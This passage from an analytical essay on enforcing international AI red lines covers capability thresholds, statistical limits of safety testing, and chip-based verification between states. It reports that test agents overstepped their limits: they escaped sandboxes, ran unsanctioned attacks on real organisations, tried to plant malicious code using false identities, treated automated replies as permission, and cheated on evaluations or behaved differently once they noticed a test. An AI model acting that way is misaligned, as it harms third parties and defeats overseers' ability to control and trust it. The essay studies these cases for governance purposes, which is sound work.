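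The essay's criticism of the wording is persuasive, but its preference for Anthropic's lower multiple fits badly with its own evidence, because a threshold that takes effect earlier requires better measurements. It cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, of how fast training methods become more efficient. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the slowest pace in that range takes about three times as long as the fastest. With that much uncertainty about the normal pace, researchers could easily miss a doubling of it. A fivefold jump would be easier to see, though according to the essay even this might go unnoticed if it lasted only a few months.

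The essay would replace OpenAI's wording with a figure from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. Development would halt when that length reached two months, about the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. This is the kind of arbitrary but definite line that Segerie has in mind. But METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, far below the proposed two months, which is more than 300 working hours.

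A public incident has already tested OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and attacked another company. Fortune (2026) asked experts whether the models had reached Critical. One thought the threshold might require a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

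The next month, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached the threshold. So a company can apply a threshold of this kind, at least to a model far enough over it. The dispute in July was about a borderline case, where a regulator would most need exact wording.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who signed the call, thinks company frameworks could eventually need to become widely mandated standards, according to Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. OpenAI's own proposal is milder. It includes shared measures of progress towards self-improvement, and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports.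 OpenAI says it does not intend these as a system of licensing, compulsory pre-release checks or model approval.

### The self-improvement line in 2026

The campaign's own red line would forbid systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Two companies have since published figures that can be used to test it. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Segerie counted the figure among the year's warning signs. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work.

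Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers get 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every eight hours of human labour. The agents write code, run experiments and fix faults. They seldom do high-level planning, and people still set priorities, assess results and decide what to release. "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today," OpenAI wrote in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

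Neither company appears to have broken a rule about behaviour, because managers at both chose to give this work to AI and could stop it, which is authorisation in the ordinary sense. A rule about ability is harder to assess. A model that leads a quarter of a laboratory's research under supervision might be able to do some of it unsupervised, but the published figures show only how the companies organise the work and don't measure what the models could do alone.

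The answer also depends on whether people have to authorise a whole research programme once, each project, or each change to a model. If one approval covers the programme, a company can hardly break the rule except by accident, since it will always have approved its own research. The rule would then apply to systems that escape their developers' control but not to the process that the organisers say it was meant to restrain. If every change needs approval, the rule is much stricter, but somebody has to read all the changes.

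At OpenAI's ratio, a researcher who spent all day reviewing would have about two and a half hours to check each day's worth of agent work. That may be enough for routine code, but as the ratio rises, people are likely to approve work that nobody has read, even though the form would still be fully completed. Participants in London expected companies and governments to claim that superficial oversight was sufficient, especially on national security grounds. They also observed that AI-driven self-improvement had already begun and that any limit on it would therefore look arbitrary.

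Arbitrariness is the smaller problem, for the reason Segerie gave. A treaty body could forbid developers to let AI lead more than a set share of their research, say half. But it could not safely rely on the reported share if each company defined "leads" for itself. The cap also would not show whether the people supervising the rest of the research were paying attention.

An inspector could test whether reviewers catch faulty changes by slipping a few among an agent's proposals and counting how many the reviewers stop, as airports test screeners with dummy weapons. The IDAIS wording would add a further check by requiring human assistance as well as approval, though it does not say how much assistance.

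## What evidence a developer would have to produce

Even when a threshold clearly defines a violation, someone still has to show that a particular person or system has crossed it or will not cross it. A line on use requires showing what a person did, a capability threshold requires showing what a system can do, and a line on behaviour requires showing what a system will do in situations it may never have encountered.

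### Proving that somebody crossed a line on use

Prosecutors could enforce most red lines on how AI is used much as they enforce other criminal law. To convict a police chief of using AI to follow protesters through a city, they would have to prove only that the chief had done it. The chief's orders, the software contract, the camera logs and staff testimony might be enough. The prosecutors would not need to know how the model works, and its developer might have to hand over records but would not have to prove anything.

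An accuser's task is much harder when no record shows the harm. The Future Society reports that participants in the London workshop saw serious difficulty in defining "material" manipulation and in proving that an AI system had caused a specific psychological harm, since the effects vary from person to person and often appear late. Several argued that the industry's push for "quantifiable evidence" before anyone acts could leave some systemic harms permanently unaddressed.

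Suppose a regulator suspects that a companion chatbot makes teenagers withdraw from their friends. To measure the effect, the regulator would need a similar group of teenagers who don't use the chatbot, perhaps a year of follow-up, and usage data that only the company holds. The company would probably have replaced the model before the study ended, and could then say that the result no longer applied.

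This is a persuasive objection to any rule that makes governments wait for measured harm, but not to measurement itself. The workshop also produced recommendations for controlled studies of manipulation and for rules on children's AI about as strict as those for medicines. Under such rules, a company would have to demonstrate safety before selling its product, so a lack of good measurements would count against the company rather than the regulator.

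### Showing that a system lacks an ability

Under a capability threshold, a developer could argue either that its model cannot do the dangerous thing or that its safeguards stop people from getting the model to do it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published a template for arguing "inability" to carry out cyberattacks (November 2024) and an example of an argument from safeguards (May 2025).

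Inability is easy to show for a weak model, because a model that fails at every step of a simplified task will presumably fail at the real one. But the result applies only to the model tested. AISI spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would break in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. A regulator who had accepted an inability argument for Sol would have learned almost nothing about the company's next model.

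Failure in a test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the tester may not have tried hard enough. AISI said its results showed the models' minimum abilities, not their upper limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours. A tester who had stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. AISI added that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human steering the agent could improve the results.

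Tests can also overstate a model's ability. The simulated network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. For a red line, though, overestimating a model's ability is less dangerous than underestimating it.

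A developer may also have to admit that it cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admitted this about Astra before it had established that the model had Critical ability. OpenAI was applying the burden of proof to itself, at least to that extent.

The argument then has to rest on safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk. It also checked that jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules) from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked, and used automated attackers to search for new ones. These tests are good evidence about the jailbreaks OpenAI knows of, but weaker evidence about others.

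The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had to look for the rest of the evidence itself. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported that every system AISI had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. However, the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works against a model's safety rules in general, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement.

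Regulators could turn that measurement into a rule, for example by requiring that a skilled team with a stated budget fail to find a universal jailbreak within a month. Such a rule would be testable and much more useful than a general promise of strong safeguards. But it would only make the line harder to cross, whereas a red line is supposed to hold under any circumstances.

Most safeguards stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then remove the filters or retrain the model. The developer of an open model would have to show that it lacks dangerous capabilities and would still lack them after others retrain it. One possible method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this on protein models in October 2026 and found that the filtering was effective, but that its effects would not necessarily last through further training.

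### Showing that a system will not do something

Under a red line on behaviour, a developer has to show that its system won't do the forbidden thing, even if it can. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, made the case for this requirement to American senators, proposing that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as the makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines do.

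He conceded that "safe" is too general and ill-defined to serve as a legal requirement, but said governments could at least demand proof that a system will not do certain obviously unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, divulging classified information or defaming real people. He called these demands necessary but not sufficient for safety, because a system that met them could still cause harm in other ways. He also expected them to push developers into research on making AI predictable and controllable.

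Russell's essay for UNESCO, *Make AI safe or make safe AI?*, contrasts building a system and then trying to make it safe with building only the kinds of system whose safety developers can demonstrate. Under his version of red lines, a developer has fewer things to prove but must still prove them before release.

Other scientists asked for proof even earlier, in a joint statement calling on developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators during training as well as before deployment. The Center for Human-Compatible AI reproduces the statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

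The organisers of the Global Call take Russell's position. In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, they write that red lines "should require proof in advance" that systems will not cross them. They add that developers "probably" cannot supply this proof for many current systems based on large language models.

One reason is that language models are opaque. An engineer can explain why a lift won't fall by pointing to the cable, the brakes and the greatest load they will bear. A language model's behaviour comes from an enormous number of weights, sometimes trillions, that nobody chose individually. Anyone with access can look at them, as Russell told the senators, but they are largely impossible to understand. A developer therefore cannot inspect the weights and work out that the model will never copy itself, so it has to observe the whole system and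 hope that the observations are representative.

The other reason is that language models learn by imitating human writing, including the writing of people who lie, make threats and try to stay alive. The organisers think that a proper analysis of such a model, if anyone could do one, would probably show that it will cross the line. Better tools for looking inside models would remove the first obstacle, but if the second reason is right, they would mainly produce evidence against the developer.

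The argument from imitation is the weaker of the two, because developers do a great deal of training after the imitation stage, rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour. OpenAI says that changes to its pre-training data and to the grading in later training have made Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But later training can also teach a system to finish its task by any means that works. When agents broke the rules in a British test in July 2026, AISI concluded that they had done so to complete the task it had set them. An agent could do that without having imitated a wish to survive, so the organisers' prediction may be right for a reason they did not give.

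### What a clean record can prove

If nobody can derive a system's behaviour from its design, the developer has to run trials and count violations. The mathematics is short. Let *p* be the chance that the system breaks the rule in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

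(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, a developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the system breaks the rule less than once in 100 trials. The developer needs 30,000 clean trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, and 3 billion to show a rate below 1 in a billion.

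Even a very low rate of violations may be too high for a widely used product. Suppose a company runs 3 million trials without a violation, showing that its chatbot breaks a rule in fewer than one conversation in a million. If the true rate is just below that, and 1.2 billion people each have one conversation a week, the chatbot will break the rule about 1,200 times a week. A government might tolerate that many undisclosed impersonations, but it would hardly accept that many pieces of usable advice on making a nerve agent.

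Trials that consist of a short conversation cost little, but AISI's median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million, which a large developer could afford. Three billion runs would cost about $500 billion.

A single violation raises the number of trials needed to show a violation rate below 1 in 10,000 from 30,000 to about 47,000. The developer would usually retrain the model after a violation, and strictly the count would then start again, because the earlier trials tested a different model. A regulator would also have to know about every attempt, because if a company tested twenty versions that all broke the rule at exactly the forbidden rate, it could expect one to pass by luck.

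Segerie defended arbitrary thresholds using the example of a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. To prove by observation that a reactor met this threshold, an operator would need 30,000 years of operation without an accident. Nuclear engineers instead estimate the risk from the failure rates of the reactor's parts. AI developers cannot do this, because nobody can yet say reliably which parts of a large model produce which behaviour.

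### Why the formula makes developers look safer than they are

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use, but some users deliberately search for inputs that make a system fail. In the OECD.AI article, the organisers point out that jailbreaks are not random errors and often come from intensive, directed search, so statistical bounds alone are insufficient. If one prompt in a trillion defeated a model's safeguards, a random test of 3 billion prompts would have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. An attacker who found it by searching could publish it, and thousands of people could use it the next day. The failure rate for those people would be close to 100 per cent, even though the developer's statistics were accurate.

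Models may also recognise when they are being tested. If a system behaves well only when it detects a test, the developer can run billions of trials without a failure and learn nothing about how it behaves elsewhere. AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) simulated work as a research assistant inside an AI laboratory to examine whether four models would sabotage safety research, and whether they could tell a test from real use.

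A further assumption is that the testers notice every violation, and AISI found in July 2026 that it had not been watching closely enough. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with seven models. To measure what the models could do, AISI had switched on internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world.

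Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 acted outside its instructions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). The five other models had no violations, but they shared only 44 runs, or about nine each. Nine clean runs are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 28 per cent, so these records are very weak evidence that the models stay within their instructions.

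The percentages are also less reliable than they look, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it left. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the task, so the agent wrongly believed it had no permitted way to succeed. However, in some runs agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI noted that the prompt named the networks agents could attack and several they could not, but did not specify how they were allowed to use the open internet. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were affecting real people.

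The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team caught it on 28 July through general monitoring not designed to watch the test. AISI is now auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Until the audit is finished, AISI can't be sure that all the runs it counted as clean were clean.

AISI published a safer follow-up test on 28 September. It ran OpenAI's models in a simulation, with the cyber filters off again, and counted how often they completed an attack on software outside their task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI narrowed the instructions and limited the task to a list of local systems.

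Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An inspector applying a rule against unauthorised attacks would have to decide whether the rule covers an attack that followed such a reply. Presumably it does, since nobody had approved the attack, but a drafter who had not seen this test might not have thought to say so.

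These results seem to contradict OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI based the claim on a new set of evaluations, and also ran a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Both findings could be true. A company that samples its own everyday work will mostly see ordinary behaviour, while AISI used what it had learned from earlier incidents to look for a known kind of failure. The violation rate depends heavily on who chooses the trials, so a regulator who let developers choose them would be giving away much of its power. (How inspectors from one state might run tests on another's models is a separate difficulty.)

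AISI's approach also has a gap, because testers can search only for failures they have thought of. AISI calls the detection of new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question". Its main caveat about the September results is that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation, though the result is alarming either way. An evaluator can show with one transcript that a system breaks a rule, but no number of transcripts will show that it never does. According to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026), Russell told a conference in Paris that AI systems' behaviour in tests should already be making policymakers act. Using test results this way is reasonable, and easier than using them to certify a system as safe.

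### What other kinds of evidence can add

Evaluations are one form of evidence that a regulator might accept. The table compares them with uplift studies, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting) and formal proof (a mathematical demonstration that a program obeys a precise rule for every possible input).

| Form of evidence | What it can establish today | What it leaves open |
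|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | That a model has an ability or has broken a rule, and roughly how often under the conditions tested | Rare failures, untried attacks, and different behaviour outside tests |
| Uplift study | How much a model helped a particular group with a particular task | More skilled users, later models and rare successes |
| Safety case | Which claims and assumptions the developer relies on, and whether they fit together | Whether the assumptions are true |
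| Formal proof | That ordinary software around a model enforces an exact rule | What a frontier model itself will do |

An uplift study can measure the help a model might give a human attacker, which the Zero Energy test did not do because AISI tested the models alone. But the rule of three also applies to the study's participants. If researchers give a model to 60 novices and none completes a stand-in laboratory task, up to 5 per cent of such novices might still succeed. That rate is worrying if the model has millions of users, even though very few would want to try.

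A safety case requires a developer to state its assumptions. An argument that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, for example, might depend on four claims: the model failed the tests, the tests were easier than a real attack, the testers elicited the model's full abilities, and no attacker will have much better tools. A regulator can then challenge each claim separately. An evaluator's report that more computing power improves results would weaken the last two claims. Participants in London worried, however, that AI abilities might advance too quickly for developers to write the kind of safety case that regulators require in aviation or energy.

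Formal proof is the only evidence in the table that could justify the word "never". Engineers have proved that some small operating-system kernels do exactly what their specifications require. Proving the same of a frontier model would be far harder, partly because of its size and partly because someone would first have to write an exact specification, and there is no formula for "deceives its user" or "helps to make a weapon". AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations and has to review transcripts by hand to keep it from inflating the results.

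In the OECD.AI article, the call's organisers argue that the right level of safety depends on what humanity needs to protect itself, rather than on what developers can show. They give the example of nuclear regulators, who demand an extremely low probability of failure even if the would-be operator does not yet know how to build such a plant. A developer who could not make a rigorous safety case for a system could not release it, and would have to design a different kind of system.

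Developers may be able to prove that they comply with some red lines without a new kind of AI, by proving something about the software around the model. If an agent can act only through a small program that passes on its commands, engineers might prove that the program never copies the model's weights and never connects to an unlisted computer, even if the model itself remains opaque. The proof would cover only that program, and a flaw elsewhere could still let the agent escape, as happened when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July. But it would be a much stronger argument against self-replication than any number of trials without a violation. The method would not help with the line on mass persuasion, because a manipulative chatbot does its damage through the conversations it is supposed to have.

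## How states would check each other's compliance

If engineers proved that the software around a model could never copy its weights, a national regulator could check the proof, inspect the computers and prosecute anyone who had lied about them. A foreign government could do none of this without the other state's permission, so verification between states has to work without police powers.

### Why a state is harder to check than a company

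A state can hide a dangerous model more easily than a company can. A company hiding one from its regulator must also hide it from the police, its electricity supplier and its own staff, any of whom might expose it, whereas a state commands the police and can put pressure on the others. A state can also choose which employees foreign inspectors meet, build a second, undeclared laboratory, and spend billions on deceiving its rivals if it thinks the prize is worth that much.

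States that comply with an agreement also have reasons to keep inspectors out. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a trade-off between transparency and security, because what a state reveals to prove its compliance may also help an enemy attack it. The paper cites Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services against him. Inspectors who are refused access therefore can't tell whether the state is hiding a forbidden programme.

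A state can prove that it has a powerful AI system by demonstrating it, but to prove that it has no secret one, it would have to account for everywhere the system might be. Inspectors can narrow the problem by counting a scarce input, such as AI chips. If a state declares a million chips and shows what 950,000 of them are doing, a secret project can have at most the other 50,000, plus any chips the state didn't declare.

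Spies can look for undeclared chips, but a government that finds some may be unable to say so, since publishing the evidence might expose its source. Intelligence can therefore help discourage a rival from cheating, but it is less useful for convincing other countries that the rival has cheated.

### Counting chips and checking what they do

Harack and his colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in 2025, deliberately chose assumptions that make compliance hard to check. They assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better methods will quickly raise what a given number of chips can do. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties will have to cover that work too.

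*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also considers states that are determined to conceal violations, but covers only activity that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the cheating states are rich, but also that governments badly want the agreement to work. The report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt.

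The three reports agree on a good deal, but their authors overlap, so the agreement is less reassuring than it would be from separate teams. Scher co-wrote the Oxford report, as did Miles Brundage, a co-author of the Baker report.

The reports' proposals all start from chips, because chips are physical and few companies can make the best ones, whereas people can copy data and algorithms without leaving a trace. Only ASML, a Dutch company, supplies the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. The table combines the main proposals.

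| Mechanism | What it could show | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which code and model a chip ran | Some leading chips have such features now; new ones would take years to spread | A state might extract a chip's secret key, or distrust the foreign company that made it |
| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Months to two years for a first version | Both sides must trust the device and seal the hardware around it |
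| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | After more research | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
| Physical inspection | How many chips a site has, and how they are connected | At once, if states allow it | Inspectors cannot see what a chip is computing |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Soon | States can pick loyal staff and limit who meets inspectors |
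| Intelligence and satellites | Large undeclared sites | States already use them | They reveal little about what happens inside |

The taps and the chip features are most useful in combination with a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from a file. It lets someone prove later that they have not changed the file, without revealing its contents now. Suppose China wants to know what an American data centre did in March. Devices in the building would calculate a commitment for each piece of work as it happened and send it to Chinese inspectors. In April the inspectors would choose some pieces at random. The Americans would bring the files for those pieces to a secure computer that both countries trusted, which would check that each file matched its string, run the agreed tests and report only whether the work had complied with the rules. Since the inspectors would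 choose after receiving the strings, the Americans could not prepare clean files for the pieces being tested.

The difficult part is building a computer that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build, guard and monitor together, perhaps in a third country. They admit that the security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and say the future of AI verification depends heavily on whether such a centre is feasible. If automated tests could not settle a dispute, human assessors might have to examine the secrets themselves, then live apart from most of society for a while so they could not pass them on.

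Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that governments probably could after a few years of serious effort. They estimate that a crash programme covering a small number of important data centres would take about a year, and that broader coverage would take one to three years. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about technology, since they think the vast majority of the mechanisms need years of research first, but they argue that physical access can often make up for missing devices. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. Yet they still expect states to be able to get round the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers have built and attacked them. (Their report is a working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review.)

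Researchers disagree more about how useful people are as sources of evidence. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of agreement. Harack and colleagues think these methods have severe limitations when the stakes are high, because a state can keep witnesses away from inspectors. Baker and colleagues say the methods' effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. That seems right, and it favours rules on large projects, since a state would find it much harder to keep several hundred engineers quiet than six.

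### What inspectors could see under four red lines

To check the ban on giving AI launch authority over nuclear weapons, an inspector would need to follow a launch order from the warning sensors to the missile crew and see where a person decides and what software advises them. No nuclear power would show this to a rival, because the rival could use the knowledge to block the order in a war. From outside, a bunker where an officer makes the decision looks the same as one where an officer approves whatever the software recommends. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as Perimeter, for ordering a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead, and the public learned of it only after the Soviet collapse.

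The nuclear red line might still hold without inspections. A government has strong reasons not to let software start a nuclear war, and a secret violation would gain it little in peacetime. The temptation to cross the line would be greatest in a crisis, if commanders thought the other side's machines were deciding faster than their own people could. A promise that nobody can check is also least reassuring then.

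Inspectors can at least physically examine an autonomous weapon. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state might show that the AI in a drone has no connection to the trigger, or that the drone's computer is too weak for full autonomy. But an enemy could use almost any detail of the design to devise countermeasures, and the owner could install different software as soon as the inspectors left. The owner could also obey the rule on the drone itself and have an automated system elsewhere send the order to fire. The drone would then need a constant link to that system, and an enemy might jam the link.

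States could also check a weapon's conduct afterwards. The drone would log what it did, the army would immediately publish cryptographic commitments to those logs, and neutral reviewers would read the logs once the war was over. Years of delay might be tolerable if the aim is to deter the worst conduct, though the reviewers would learn a lot about how the army fights. Wreckage might also show which model a weapon had loaded, if someone designed chips that kept a readable fingerprint of it. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years of serious work. They add that diplomats discussing such weapons now favour softer measures, in which each state largely checks itself.

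Checking whether a model can copy itself is harder than checking whether it has done so. A model with this ability looks like any other file, so an inspector would have to test it. A government might supply a weaker model, or one trained to hide the ability until it receives a password. The inspector would have to use a fingerprint of the weights to confirm that the tested model is the one in use. Someone would also have to confirm that the government had no other models, which would require accounting for its chips.

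An actual copy leaves a trace, because a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte or more, all of which has to cross a network to reach a computer elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart propose using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. Inspectors wouldn't need to understand the model to enforce a rule that no weights leave the building. They would have more trouble with copies inside the building, where the operator might be running hundreds of legitimate ones. The campaign's wording forbids only unauthorised replication, so a government accused of breaking the rule could reply that it had authorised the copy.

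Compliance with the ban on systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction is hard to test. Good test questions about making a nerve agent are sensitive, so the inspecting state would not want to give them to a rival, while the rival would not want to give away its model. The neutral data centre is designed for this situation. A single test would not be enough, because even a relatively small amount of use might help someone create a biological weapon, as Harack and colleagues point out. Inspectors would have to examine a large proportion of everything people asked the model.

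Checking the training data would be less intrusive. A treaty could bar data on making weapons, and developers could use their records to show that they had left it out. But Harack and colleagues warn that widely known science might be enough for a model to produce dangerous insights. Anyone with a copy of the model could also train it further on the missing material. Neither the model's ability nor the extra training would be visible from outside. The first physical evidence might be a small laboratory, possibly in a country with no AI industry to inspect.

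### What inspectors could see under a halt

A ban on large training runs gives inspectors something to count. Suppose a treaty forbids any run of more than 10²⁷ operations, and assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and the run takes

10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

A violator would need about 480,000 chips to finish in two months. Each chip draws about a kilowatt, including cooling, so even the slower run would use about 100 megawatts for most of a year. To hide it, the violator would have to conceal the chip purchases, the power supply and the people running the chips.

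Inspectors would only have to show that a site had too little spare computing capacity for a forbidden training run, not work out what the resulting model could do. Specialists call this compute accounting. If the operators of a site with 100,000 chips could account for 95 per cent of its computing over a year, the remaining 5 per cent would amount to about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a sixteenth of the limit. But twenty such sites in one country would together have enough unexplained computing for a run above the limit, provided that developers could train one model across all of them. Training across sites is the first of the pessimistic assumptions in the Oxford report, and Scher and Thiergart think it may force inspectors to monitor even relatively small data centres.

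Another proposed method is cruder and would not require access to code. Inspectors would check that a data centre had divided its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still run finished models to answer users' questions, because text is a small amount of data, but they could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts that training requires.

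Changing an existing model takes far less computing than training a large one. If retraining a model to help with weapons took a hundred-thousandth of the computing in the forbidden run, 100 chips could finish the job in about three days. A country could easily hide the work in the unexplained 5 per cent of almost any data centre. Harack and colleagues consider such retraining nearly impossible to govern fully once copies of a model's weights are widespread, and Baker and colleagues mostly exclude small-scale work. A model that complied with a red line on the day of the inspection might therefore break it by the end of the week, but a country could not start and finish a 290-day training run in that time.

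This advantage shrinks as training methods improve. Suppose the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, a pace within the range that Epoch AI estimated. After two years, a developer could train the same model with an eighth of the computing, using 100,000 chips for 36 days or 12,500 chips for 290 days. After four years, about 1,600 chips running for 290 days would be enough, fewer than the thousands that Baker and colleagues designed their methods to cover. Treaty members could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to inspect more and more ordinary data centres, and eventually university laboratories.

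A limit on operations is also only a proxy for danger. The Statement on Superintelligence would prohibit a kind of AI, not a size of training run, so its supporters would have to convert the ban into a limit on operations before anybody could check it this way. If a model below the limit were superintelligent, inspectors could find out only by testing it, and they would face the same difficulties as under a red line.

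A capability threshold takes more work to check in a rival state than a limit on training runs. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that declared models and outputs were produced as the state claims, that they pass the required tests, that known data centres have no unexplained activity, and that no large hidden data centres exist. A limit on the size of training runs mostly doesn't need the tests, but a threshold for hacking ability needs all four, because a state could otherwise present a harmless model and keep a dangerous one elsewhere. However, a strict halt increases the reward for cheating, since a country that secretly continued would pull ahead of rivals who had stopped, so inspectors enforcing a halt would need to be surer of their results.

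### What two weapons conventions suggest

The organisers cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that rival states can agree on binding rules. The two treaties have very different arrangements for checking compliance, and that difference matters more to the red-lines proposal than their existence.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, has no inspectors and no formal verification procedure. The Soviet Union was one of its sponsors but broke it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, partly under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government officially acknowledged the truth only in 1992, under President Yeltsin.

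Harack and colleagues give two main reasons for the lack of inspections. The great powers thought covert violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security, partly because they had nuclear weapons to fall back on. Effective inspections would also have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies, since defensive and offensive work are hard to tell apart. Only the second reason clearly applies to AI. Governments that regard AI as central to their power would worry far more about a rival's secret programme, and they would have no obvious substitute to fall back on.

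Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 after decades of argument about verification, states declare their stocks and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check them. According to *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the organisation has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. That figure excludes any weapons that states did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Members may also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

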